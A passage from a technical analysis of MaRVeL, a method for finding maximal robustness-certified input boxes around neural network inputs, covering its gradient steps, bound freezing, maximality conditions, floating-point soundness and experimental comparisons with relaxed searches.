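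$$\Delta u_i=1+\lambda_0\frac{r_i}{\bar r},\qquad \Delta l_i=-1+\lambda_0\frac{r_i}{\bar r}.$$

Every interval therefore widens by 2, regardless of the gradient. The margin term only shifts each interval towards the side where the margin is higher. One feature's interval can become wider than another's only after some bound reaches the original input, the end of its permitted range or a frozen value.

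Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe the step as expanding the bounds away from the weakest points. This direction is a heuristic. It works as long as the margin stays high on the far side, but the gradient at a weakest point doesn't measure the margin on that side.

Derivatives at weakest points on opposite ends of an interval can also cancel. With the margin $1-|x|$ and a symmetric region, the derivatives at the two ends are +1 and −1, so their average is zero and the formula for $\lambda$ would divide by zero. A solver that returns only one of the tied points avoids this, but two rival classes with similar margins at opposite ends can still cancel most of each other's influence.

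### One step on the two-input example

With the parallel lines, the search widened the wrong feature in the two-input example, where the margin is $1-1.5x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-0.8x_2$. Suppose MaRVeL has reached a box in which both upper bounds are positive. The margin is smallest at the upper corner, where the neuron is active, so the network's gradient there is (−0.5, −0.8). The size gradient has length 2, and the margin gradient, which includes each derivative twice, has length 1.33, so $\lambda\approx 0.99\times 2/1.33\approx 1.48$.

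The table shows how each bound moves before normalisation. The last column instead uses the envelope theorem's derivatives, which are zero for both lower bounds and raise $\lambda$ to 2.10.

| Bound | Size term | Margin derivative in MaRVeL | MaRVeL's move | Move with envelope derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, $x_1$ | −1 | −0.5 | −1.74 | −1 |
| Upper, $x_1$ | +1 | −0.5 | +0.26 | −0.05 |
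| Lower, $x_2$ | −1 | −0.8 | −2.19 | −1 |
| Upper, $x_2$ | +1 | −0.8 | −0.19 | −0.68 |

MaRVeL raises the upper bound of $x_1$ and lowers that of $x_2$, so it correctly favours $x_1$. The envelope derivatives rank the two features in the same order, but with them the upper bound of $x_1$ could grow only once $\lambda_0$ fell below about 0.94.

In later steps the lower bounds soon reach −1, the end of the permitted range, and stop there. From then on, the search trades one upper bound against the other. If $\lambda_0$ stays near 0.99 for long enough, the upper bound of $x_1$ reaches 1 while that of $x_2$ falls towards 0. The upper bound of $x_2$ starts to grow once $\lambda_0$ falls below about 0.83, and stops at 0.625. The resulting region is the maximum, with a total width of 3.625.

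If $\lambda_0$ falls almost to zero early on, the size term pushes both upper bounds outwards at nearly the same speed. They stop together at about 0.77, and the total width is 3.54. This box is maximal, but it is not the largest. How fast $\lambda_0$ falls therefore affects which maximal region the search finds.

Starting the search from the original input is harder, because (0, 0) lies exactly where the neuron switches. Deep-learning software usually treats the ReLU's slope at 0 as 0, which makes the gradient (−1.5, −0.8). The upper bound of $x_1$ then stays at 0 until $\lambda_0$ drops below about 0.80, while the upper bound of $x_2$ grows. During those steps, the real network's gradient misdirects the search in the same way as the relaxed one.

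### Freezing bounds after a failure

When a box fails verification, MaRVeL returns to the last robust box. To avoid proposing almost the same failed box again, it uses a method from program synthesis called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). In CEGIS, a program that searches for other programs uses each counterexample to rule out further candidates. In MaRVeL, the counterexamples are weakest points that the network misclassifies.

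For each misclassified point, MaRVeL lists the bounds whose latest move let the point into the box. Suppose the last robust box had upper bounds of 2.0 for two features, and the failed box has 2.1 for both. For a misclassified point at (2.05, 2.08), MaRVeL lists both upper bounds, because keeping either at 2.0 would exclude the point. For a second misclassified point at (2.07, 1.0), it lists only the first feature's upper bound. Freezing only that bound at 2.0 excludes both points. A smallest set of bounds that, when frozen, excludes every misclassified point is called a minimal hitting set.

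In the experiments, MaRVeL instead freezes every bound in the union of the lists, which in this case means both upper bounds. It sets them to their values in the last robust box and doesn't move them again. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that misclassified inputs cluster, so using one bound to exclude one of these inputs often leaves its neighbours to cause the next failure. With less restrictive rules, the search spent many more rounds on failed boxes. Within a one-hour limit, the best of these rules reached only 80% of the average width achieved with the union.

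The union may freeze bounds that could still have moved outwards. In a box around an image, a weakest point often lies at or near a corner, where it touches one bound of nearly every pixel. A single failure could then freeze every touched bound that had just moved outwards, which may be hundreds of the 1,568 bounds for an MNIST image.

Freezing also ensures that the search ends. Under the union rule, each failure freezes at least one more bound, so an MNIST box can fail at most 1,568 times. Between failures, either the box grows or $\lambda_0$ shrinks. MaRVeL stops when every bound is either frozen or at the end of its permitted range, or when $\lambda_0$ falls below a minimum.

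### A run of 90 steps

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trace one search on a network with three layers of ten neurons and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The network assigns the original input, (0.075, 0.93), to class 7.

| Step | Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 only | 0.93 only | DeepPoly rules out all rivals but class 8 |
| 25 | 0.075 to 0.32 | 0.75 to 1 | The upper bound of $x_2$ reaches its limit and freezes |
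| 55 | 0.075 to 0.61 | 0.65 to 1 | The box approaches the boundary with class 8 |
| 89 | failed | failed | A misclassified point at (0.88, 0.649) freezes the right and lower sides |
| 90 | failed | failed | A misclassified point at (0.055, 0.649) freezes the left side |
| Result | 0.065 to 0.878 | 0.649 to 1 | All four bounds are frozen |

At step 1, the DeepPoly filter leaves one MILP to solve instead of nine. By step 55 the box has grown far to the right, but its left side still lies at the original input. The weakest point is then at (0.075, 0.66), near the lower left corner, and the gradient there points up and to the right. MaRVeL's shared derivative keeps the left side in place and moves the right side further out, although the true derivative for the right side is zero. Moving the right side out helps at first, because the margin against class 8 is higher on that side.

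By step 86 the box is close to class 6 on the right. The solver returns one weakest point for class 8 at (0.065, 0.65) and another for class 6 at (0.87, 0.64). Their derivatives in $x_1$ probably have opposite signs and partly cancel, leaving the size term to push both sides outwards. The right side fails three steps later, and the left side one step after that.

At step 89, freezing either the right or the lower side would have excluded the misclassified point, but MaRVeL freezes both. In this run the union rule does not visibly harm maximality, because every side of the final box touches a boundary or the end of the range. The box is still not the largest possible one.

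### When the result is maximal

The problem that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen set themselves asks for a robust box that cannot grow and is also the largest such box. Their theorem covers only the first two requirements. It states that MaRVeL returns a maximal region under four conditions:

- MaRVeL freezes minimal hitting sets rather than unions.
- The steps are small.
- The MILP verifier is precise.
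- The search ends because every bound has frozen, not because $\lambda_0$ has become too small.

The argument depends on the size term. If the objective were size alone, every free bound would move outwards at every step. A bound could stop only when it reached the end of its range or when moving it further would include a misclassified input. The margin term can hold a free bound back, but $\lambda_0$ falls when growth slows, so the size term eventually outweighs it. The argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the gradient, so a search with a much worse gradient could also satisfy the theorem if it kept the size term and froze the same bounds.

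The published proof is a sketch and does not seem to cover one case. Suppose MaRVeL freezes the right side of a box to exclude a point near the lower right corner. The margin term might later pull the lower side inwards, and a different misclassified point could stop the lower side from moving back. The first point would then stay outside the box even if the right side moved out a little, but the right side is frozen. Ruling this out would require a further argument or a rule for releasing frozen bounds.

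The reported experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions because they use the union rule. For this rule, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen guarantee only that each time MaRVeL freezes a new group of bounds, at least one of them is at its maximum. The 90-step run froze two groups after failures, one with two bounds and one with a single bound. The guarantee therefore covers two of those three bounds, although the drawing shows that all three are maximal. In an image with hundreds of bounds in each group, the guarantee would cover only a small fraction of them.

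The verifier is also not always precise. MaRVeL uses 0-or-1 switches for at most 200 neurons in each layer, choosing those with the widest range between their lower and upper bounds. It uses DeepPoly's linear constraints for the rest. The switches cover every neuron in the five networks with hidden layers of 50 or 100 neurons, but not in the other seven networks tested. For those seven, the solver minimises the output of a partly relaxed network. The input it returns may not be the weakest point of the real network, so MaRVeL may compute an accurate gradient at the wrong input. The solver may also reject a robust box.

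MaRVeL also stops each MILP after 100 seconds and takes the best solution found by then. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state that this can reduce accuracy but not soundness. That is true only if the decision rests on the lower bound the solver has proved so far. The margin at the best input found can be higher than the true minimum, so a positive margin there doesn't prove that the margin is positive throughout the box.

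### What freezing, λ₀ and exact encoding contribute

To measure the effect of freezing, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared full runs with runs that stopped at the first failed box. Each run had a limit of one hour, and each network had 50 inputs. The table shows the average width of an interval in five of the 12 networks:

| Dataset and network | Stop at first failure | With freezing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
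| MNIST, layers of 100 neurons | 0.093 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, layers of 50 neurons | 0.147 | 0.191 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, layers of 400 neurons | 0.015 | 0.047 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 0.010 | 0.041 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 0.003 | 0.005 | 1.7 |

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that freezing makes the average width 1.8 times larger. This matches the mean of the 12 ratios, but the two largest raise that mean considerably. The median is about 1.3.

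The full runs also took longer, averaging 34 minutes on the fully connected networks, compared with 8 minutes for runs that stopped at the first failure. The extra time does not explain the gain, because a version that continued after failures but froze nothing used the whole hour and ended with almost the same widths as the version that stopped.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested seven values of $\lambda_0$ from 0.01 to 10 on the MNIST network with layers of 50 neurons. Values near 1 gave the widest boxes, and the formula for the step suggests why. With a tiny $\lambda_0$, the search extends all bounds equally, regardless of where the weakest points are. With $\lambda_0=10$, most of each step slides the intervals instead of widening them. Because MaRVeL normalises the step, each interval then widens about seven times more slowly than with $\lambda_0=0.99$, at least until $\lambda_0$ falls.

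On the same network, raising the number of exactly encoded neurons per layer from 10 to 50 increased both the average width and the running time. At 50, the encoding has no relaxation left. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better gradient, because a more exact verifier also accepts boxes that a looser one rejects.

### Cost and the choice of verifier

A round of MaRVeL consists of one run of DeepPoly, up to one MILP per rival class, and a forward and a backward pass for each weakest point. The MILPs take most of the time, so MaRVeL solves them in parallel. If every round reached the 100-second limit, an hour would allow only 36 rounds. The largest network in the experiments had 4,368 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues could handle far larger networks because most neurons were stable, but MaRVeL's search enlarges the region, which makes more neurons unstable and the MILPs harder to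 solve.

MaRVeL can take up to an hour per input, so it suits studying a few dozen inputs better than certifying a whole dataset. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers all inputs rather than the region around one. It searches for the lowest confidence level at which a given kind of perturbation can no longer change any input's classification.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen expect better exact verifiers to make MaRVeL faster. A branch-and-bound verifier could decide whether each box is robust, but MaRVeL also needs a weakest point, where the margin is smallest. Branch-and-bound may not find one, because it can stop once it has shown that the margin is positive everywhere.

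One way round this is to have the verifier check that the margin stays above a threshold $\tau$ rather than above zero. If the check fails, the verifier returns an input with a margin of at most $\tau$. Binary search over $\tau$ then finds an input whose margin is as close to the minimum as desired. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this procedure and noted that any verifier can incorporate the threshold through a change to the output layer's bias. Each search takes several checks, so replacing the MILP solver with a branch-and-bound verifier would save time only if each check were several times faster.

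It would take less computation to find approximate weakest points with an ordinary gradient attack and use the verifier only for the yes-or-no decision. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) combines attacks and proofs in a related way. Its method searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and, if that fails, uses the best point found to help guide the proof. Since MaRVeL's direction is already a heuristic, an approximate weakest point may be good enough. The attack could miss a weak spot and steer the box towards it, but the verifier would still reject any box that contained a misclassified input.

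### Rounding errors near a decision boundary

The certificates described so far assume that both the network and the verifier calculate with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can reverse the sign of a margin that is close to zero. A maximal region is especially vulnerable to these errors because it ends where the margin reaches zero.

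Jia and Rinard showed that such errors can defeat MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues whose encoding MaRVeL uses. They started from images around which MIPVerify had certified a uniform ball. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could barely certify it, and then found an input in the ball with almost the smallest margin. They then made random changes of about $2\times10^{-7}$ to patches of that input, without leaving the ball, and kept those that lowered the margin.

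The tests covered 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified an input that MIPVerify had declared safe. Failures varied with the convolution method, and Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. A certificate for the ideal network may therefore hold for one implementation and fail for another, even with identical weights.

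Looser verifiers have some protection here. In Jia and Rinard's test, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images, but none of the darkened ones that MIPVerify could barely certify. CROWN's loose bounds make its certified regions too small, which also keeps them away from the boundary. CROWN is still not sound, because Jia and Rinard built a special network for which it also certified a region containing a misclassified input.

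MaRVeL's step size also gives it some protection against rounding error. Jia and Rinard moved to within about $10^{-7}$ of the point where certification fails, while MaRVeL stops at the last robust box before a failed step. In the 90-step run, it froze the right side at 0.878 after finding a misclassified point 0.002 away, at 0.88. The remaining margin will usually be far larger than the rounding error, but this isn't guaranteed. Smaller steps would bring the result closer to a maximal region but reduce this protection.

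Recent evidence on another kind of certificate also suggests that rounding rarely matters unless someone exploits it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that bounds how fast a network's output can change. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic and assumes that the network does too. With ordinary 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only for balls with radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. His search found none around test images at the radii people normally use.

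He then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This leaves the certificates unchanged in real arithmetic but magnifies rounding errors about a million times. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly. Of the 9,549 images that the certifier approved, at least 24 had a misclassified neighbour inside the supposedly safe ball. Anyone who receives a network from an untrusted source therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than someone who trained it.

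As a precaution, MaRVeL could require a small minimum margin, as Liu and colleagues do with $\delta$, instead of accepting any margin above zero. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless the minimum exceeds a proven bound on the rounding errors of both the verifier and the network. They suggest three stricter remedies. The solver could use exact fractions, but this would probably be too slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also computed exactly. The solver could instead round every bound in the safe direction, but the proof would then depend on how the network's software orders its operations. Or the network could use coarse, fixed steps for its weights and activations, so that rounding to the nearest step would remove the errors.

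None of these is yet a ready replacement for MaRVeL's solver. DeepPoly can account for rounding in the network, but the MILP solver makes the final decision. Murray lists one MILP verifier that accounts for floating-point execution, FMIPVerify, but its published tests used small networks and images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. He also notes that α-β-CROWN assumes real arithmetic in the network and in its own computation, so using it as the oracle would not remove the problem. Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

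## How much of the lost region is the gradient's fault?

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that MaRVeL's boxes were on average about five times as wide as those from the two earlier searches. MaRVeL uses a MILP solver both to certify each box and to choose the next step, so the extra width could come from more exact certificates, better directions or both. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen attribute the earlier methods' small boxes to both inexact certificates and poor directions, but they did not run a search that corrects only one of these problems.

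Their data include one measurement that does not use gradients. For most of the networks, they recorded the largest uniform ball that the MILP verifier could certify and the largest that CROWN could. Any difference in size comes from the verifiers alone.

### Two dimensions, where the best box is computable

Liu and colleagues' synthetic data have only two input features, so a brute-force search can find the maximum region. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons on such data. For each of 100 inputs, they mapped the surrounding decision boundaries with a grid search, computed all the maximal boxes and kept the one with the largest total width. MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the optimal average width, while those of the earlier methods had at most 26%. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds on average, and the earlier methods took 7.8.

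Loose certificates must explain some of the missing width. In one of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's illustrated examples, the asymmetric search returned a box that touches no decision boundary. A wrong gradient alone could not cause this, because with an exact verifier even a badly shaped box would grow until one of its sides reached a misclassified input.

The balls give a rough idea of how much width the boxes lose because the certificates are inexact. CROWN's largest ball was on average half as wide as the MILP verifier's. If exact certificates would also have doubled the width of the earlier methods' boxes, those boxes would have reached about 52% of the optimum, and the search would account for the rest of the difference from MaRVeL's 93%. MaRVeL's boxes were about 3.6 times as wide as the earlier methods', so the verifier would explain a factor of 2 and the search a factor of 1.8.

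This estimate assumes that a loose verifier shrinks boxes and balls in the same proportion. The gradient also accounts for only part of the factor of 1.8, since a symmetric box often cannot reach the optimum even with a perfect gradient.

### Seven fully connected networks

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen then ran all three searches on seven larger networks, with 50 inputs per network and a limit of one hour per input. Besides images, they used Contagio/VirusTotal, a collection of harmless and malicious PDF files that describes each file by 135 features. The table gives the average width of an interval and the average running time in minutes:

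| Dataset and neurons per layer | MaRVeL: width | Minutes | Asymmetric search: width | Minutes | Symmetric search: width | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 50 | 0.91 | 41.8 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PDF files, 100 | 0.40 | 28.2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, 50 | 0.196 | 42.2 | 0.027 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.48 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.10 | 32.6 | 0.025 | 4.2 | 0.022 | 3.12 |
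| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 0.191 | 47.0 | 0.029 | 3.9 | 0.0295 | 2.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 250 | 0.037 | 21.7 | 0.015 | 1.3 | 0.014 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 0.047 | 21.3 | 0.007 | 3.2 | 0.007 | 2.8 |

MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.2 times as wide as the symmetric boxes and 5.0 times as wide as the asymmetric ones. MaRVeL took 34 minutes per input, about 20 times as long as the earlier methods. Nobody knows the maximum region for inputs with this many features, and MaRVeL probably misses part of it too, so these ratios may understate how much the relaxed searches lose.

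### Dividing by the uniform ball

Dividing the average width of a box by the width of the largest ball that the same verifier can certify gives the gain from leaving the uniform shape. If a loose verifier shrinks balls and boxes equally, its looseness cancels out of the gain. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report the widths of the balls. The last four columns below are arithmetic on their rounded averages:

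| Dataset and neurons per layer | MILP ball | CROWN ball | MILP ball ÷ CROWN ball | Gain, MaRVeL | Gain, asymmetric | Gain, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 50 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| PDF files, 100 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 50 | 0.073 | 0.024 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 0.066 | 0.024 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
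| Fashion-MNIST, 250 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

MaRVeL's advantage over an earlier method is the ratio of their balls multiplied by the ratio of their gains. On the MNIST network with layers of 50 neurons, MaRVeL's boxes were 7.3 times as wide as those from the asymmetric search. The balls account for a factor of 3.0 and everything else for a factor of 2.4. Over all seven networks, the geometric mean of MaRVeL's advantage over the asymmetric search is 4.6, with a factor of 3.0 from the balls and 1.5 from everything else, so by this measure the verifier matters more than the search.

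The remaining factor falls as the layers get wider. It is 2.4 on each of the three networks with layers of 50 neurons, 1.4 and 1.2 on the two with layers of 100, and 0.9 on the two widest. So on small networks MaRVeL's search improves on a ball much more than the relaxed searches do, but on the widest ones it improves no more and perhaps less.

MaRVeL's own search may get worse on the two widest networks, because its encoding of them is only partly exact. This pattern therefore doesn't show that relaxed gradients improve as layers get wider. But inexact encoding cannot explain the drop between layers of 50 and 100 neurons, where the encoding is fully exact.

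The CIFAR-10 figures are too coarse to rank the methods. A ball that rounds to 0.002 could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025 wide, so a gain of 3.5 could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.0, a range that includes MaRVeL's gain of 3.1. A large gain for a relaxed search is still plausible. Liu and colleagues found a ratio of 3.27 on SVHN, which also consists of colour photographs with 3,072 features. Their ratios of 1.05 to 1.18 on ordinarily trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks are close to most of the other gains in the table.

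### The gain can hide a bad gradient

The two-input example, in which the parallel lines reverse the ranking of the two features, shows that dividing by the ball's size can fail to reveal a wrong gradient. With the exact verifier, the largest ball has a half-width of 0.77, and the best box's half-widths add up to 1.625. With the parallel lines, the certified ball has a half-width of 0.56, and the search finds a box whose half-widths add up to 1.2. The gain is therefore 1.06 with the true gradient and 1.08 with the wrong one.

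A search that combined the exact verifier with the relaxed gradient would reach only 1.4 here, which leaves about half the shortfall. The gain does not reflect this, because the ratio of the balls (1.38) is close to the ratio of the boxes (1.35), which makes the verifier appear to explain the entire difference. The ratios are close because the relaxation exaggerates the effect of widening $x_1$, and a uniform ball has to widen $x_1$ as much as $x_2$, so the same error shrinks both the ball and the box.

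A similar gain on the widest networks therefore doesn't rule out harm from the relaxed gradient. A higher gain for MaRVeL doesn't establish harm either, because the searches differ in several other ways.

### Width against volume

MaRVeL maximises the sum of the widths, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen score every method by average width, which is that sum divided by the number of features. The methods of Liu et al. and Li et al. maximise volume instead.

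This difference could produce a gap as large as the one in the table without any error in the gradient. In the earlier example with margin $2+4d_1+d_2$, where the relaxation is exact, maximizing volume changed the half-widths from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.25 and 1, which increased the average width by a factor of about 1.56. If the permitted range is wide enough, maximizing total width instead gives half-widths of 0 and 2, an increase by a factor of 2.5. The second factor is 1.6 times the first, slightly more than the average factor of 1.5 that the balls leave unexplained.

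The geometric mean of MaRVeL's widths is not reported, though it would show how MaRVeL's boxes compare on the objective that the earlier methods optimize. A MaRVeL box with a much larger average width could even have a smaller volume if many of its intervals are very narrow.

### Was the asymmetric search really Amoeba?

The asymmetric search in these tables is Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's extension of Liu and colleagues' code, not Amoeba itself, and it may use a different relaxation. This version seems to have gained little from asymmetry. In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's results, the asymmetric boxes were on average only about 4% wider than the symmetric ones, and they were slightly narrower on the Fashion-MNIST network with layers of 50 neurons. Li and colleagues reported a 33% increase for Amoeba on the Fashion-MNIST network they singled out, but they measured the geometric mean, so the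 figures are not directly comparable.

A better implementation probably would not close the gap with MaRVeL on the smallest networks. If asymmetry had made the symmetric boxes 33% larger on the Fashion-MNIST network with layers of 50, their gain would have risen from 1.2 to about 1.6, still far below MaRVeL's 2.9. With the same increase on MNIST with layers of 100, the relaxed search would have matched MaRVeL at about 1.5.

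The symmetric search also ran faster for Liu and colleagues, taking 1.41 seconds per input on an MNIST network with layers of 100 neurons, compared with 3.12 minutes for Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen on theirs. Hardware may explain much of the difference, since Liu and colleagues used a graphics processor and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used a server with two AMD processors. The networks and the number of optimisation steps may also have differed.

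### Time and freezing

All three methods had a one-hour limit, but the earlier ones stopped within a few minutes. Further steps would not have helped a gradient search that had settled at a local optimum, but the remaining time could have been used to restart from other boxes or to tune the relaxation. The symmetric search could have run seven times in the 21 minutes that MaRVeL took on the CIFAR-10 network.

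Freezing bounds after a failed box is another advantage that only MaRVeL had. In the version that stopped at the first failure, MaRVeL's gains were:

| Dataset and neurons per layer | With freezing | Stop at first failure |
|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 50 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| PDF files, 100 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 50 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 250 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
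| CIFAR-10, 400 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Both versions take their gradient from weakest points, so the difference between the columns comes from continuing after failures. Without freezing, the average factor not explained by the balls drops from 1.5 to 1.1. On CIFAR-10, MaRVeL's boxes without freezing were no wider than its verifier's uniform ball, but they were still twice as wide as the relaxed searches' boxes and took only 0.7 minutes to find.

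The factor of 1.1 probably underestimates how much a better gradient would help. A relaxed search can pass through boxes that lack a certificate and correct them later, while this version of MaRVeL stops at its first mistake.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's comparison of $\lambda_0$ values kept the verifier fixed, and it suggests that weakest points help guide the search on a small MNIST network. It doesn't show whether a relaxed gradient in the same place would have helped as much.

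### Different shapes

Heatmaps suggest that loose certificates are not the only reason the earlier methods' boxes are smaller than MaRVeL's. If loose certificates were the only reason, the boxes should have roughly the same proportions as MaRVeL's. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged the width of each pixel's interval over 50 images for each of four networks, two of them adversarially trained. The relaxed searches gave their widest intervals to background pixels. MaRVeL's intervals were wider at every pixel, and some of its widest were on the digit or the piece of clothing.

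This is the most direct sign in their data that the searches moved in different directions. But the different measures of size and the limits on pixel values could also change the shape of a box. Most background pixels in MNIST are completely black, so MaRVeL can only widen their intervals towards white. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues state their optimisation problems without these limits, so their intervals can extend below black. If Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen did not clip those intervals to the valid pixel range, the relaxed searches' intervals for background pixels would look wider than they are.

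Uncut intervals would also distort the gains. A uniform ball around a black pixel would count twice the width that any real image could use, which would make MaRVeL's gain look too small. This might explain why, on a Fashion-MNIST network with three convolutional layers, MaRVeL's boxes had an average width of 0.008 when it stopped at its first failure, slightly less than the 0.009 of its verifier's ball. A perfect search would never return less than the ball, because the ball is a box that the verifier accepts. Either the search did poorly on that network or the two widths were calculated differently.

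### Convolutional networks

Liu and colleagues' code handles only fully connected networks, so on the five convolutional networks, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL only with the largest uniform ball that its own verifier could certify. MaRVeL's boxes were 3.1 times as wide on average, ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 times. When the search stopped at the first failure, the average fell to 1.4.

These figures show how much a non-uniform box can gain, but they don't measure how much of the region is lost to relaxed gradients. A comparison with Amoeba, which handles convolutional layers, could have measured that loss, but it is missing. CROWN's balls are also missing for these networks, so the verifier's share of the lost region is unknown too.

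### The experiment that would separate the two

Separating the gradient's effect on the lost region from the verifier's requires four searches, one for each pairing of two verifiers with two sources of gradient. The relaxed methods pair a relaxed verifier with a relaxed gradient, and MaRVeL pairs a MILP verifier with a gradient from weakest points. The other two pairings are missing.

The two-input example is simple enough to fill in all four results by hand. Each search below first widens the feature that its gradient ranks as cheaper, until it reaches its limit or the verifier refuses to go further, and then widens the other. The entries are the sums of the two half-widths:

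| | Relaxed gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines certify | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Exact verifier certifies | 1.4 | 1.625 |

Correcting only the gradient makes the result worse. The true gradient points towards widening $x_1$, but with the parallel lines, widening $x_1$ to 1 uses up the whole certified bound, so $x_2$ cannot be widened at all. With a loose verifier, the search should follow the relaxed gradient, because that gradient describes the bound that determines when the search must stop.

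The share of the loss due to the gradient therefore depends on which fault is corrected first. Replacing the verifier first adds 0.2 and replacing the gradient afterwards adds 0.225, so each seems responsible for about half. In the opposite order, switching to the better gradient subtracts 0.2, and switching to the exact verifier then adds 0.625.

On real networks, the experiment should use the same inputs, starting boxes, measure of size and pixel limits in all four searches. Layers of at most 100 neurons would let the MILP solver encode every neuron exactly. All four searches would have to run without freezing, because it requires a misclassified input and CROWN does not provide one when it fails to certify a box. Each search could instead finish by extending the bounds one at a time in a fixed order, using its own verifier.

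MaRVeL already runs DeepPoly on every box, so a version that pairs the exact verifier with a relaxed gradient would need little more than a backward pass through DeepPoly's bounds. On MNIST with layers of 50 neurons, multiplying the asymmetric search's width of 0.027 by the ratio of the balls predicts a width of about 0.08 for this combination, against MaRVeL's 0.196. The result could point in several directions:

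- If the boxes came close to MaRVeL's, loose certificates would be the main fault. A search could then follow a cheap relaxed gradient and use a fast branch-and-bound verifier only to accept or reject boxes.
- If they stayed near 0.08 while the search with weakest points reached much larger boxes, the relaxed gradient would be costing more than half the width, and finding weakest points would be worth the extra time.
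- If both exact searches stayed near 0.08, the credit for MaRVeL's wide boxes would belong mostly to freezing.

Testing the other missing combination, weakest points with a relaxed verifier, would show whether the loss in the two-input example is typical. The combination has no practical use when a MILP solver supplies the points, because the solver could certify the box itself. But if weakest points helped even with loose certificates, a search could approximate them with an ordinary attack instead of a MILP solver.

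A smaller test would reuse the boxes that the relaxed searches have already found. An exact verifier could scale up each box, keeping its proportions, until it reached a misclassified input. A binary search does this in about 15 checks per box, the number that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used for each uniform ball. If the enlarged boxes were still much narrower than MaRVeL's, their shape would explain the difference, but that shape could result from either the gradient or the choice between width and volume.

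All published figures comparing MaRVeL with these two methods seem to come from its developers. An independent comparison could settle the question most easily on the three networks with layers of 50 neurons, where the balls leave the largest factor unexplained and the MILP verifier is exact.

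## What can replace the relaxed gradient?

We can search for a large certified region without a relaxed gradient or MaRVeL's weakest points by measuring the distance to the nearest misclassified input, cutting a large region down with a bound computed only a few times, or testing the input features one by one.

### The distance to the nearest misclassified input

A verifier usually takes a region and minimises the margin inside it. LEVIS, the system by Chehade and colleagues, takes a centre $x_0$ instead and looks for the nearest input with a margin of zero or less:

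$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x_0\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad m(x')\le 0.$$

A mixed-integer solver can find the true nearest violating input by modelling each ReLU with a 0-or-1 switch, as Tjeng and colleagues do. The distance from the centre to that input is the radius of the largest ball around the centre with no violating input inside it, since any such input would be nearer. Solving this one problem gives the radius, whereas a binary search calls the verifier once for every radius it tries. Chehade and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any feature because this makes the ball a cube, and neighbouring cubes leave smaller gaps than round balls do.

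The radius depends heavily on the centre. Suppose a network with one input classifies correctly between −0.3 and 0.5. A ball centred at 0 has a radius of 0.3, the distance to the left boundary. Moving the centre to 0.1 increases the radius to 0.4, and the ball then fills the whole interval.

An algorithm called LEVIS-α moves the centre in this way. It finds the nearest violating input $b$, then follows a ray from the centre in the opposite direction until it reaches another violating input. It repeats this along perpendicular rays, moves the centre to the average of all the points found, and starts again. It stops when the radius no longer changes. In the one-input example, the two points are −0.3 and 0.5, so one step moves the centre to 0.1.

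Each ray consists of the points

$$x_0+k\,(d\cos\theta+q\sin\theta),\qquad k>0,$$

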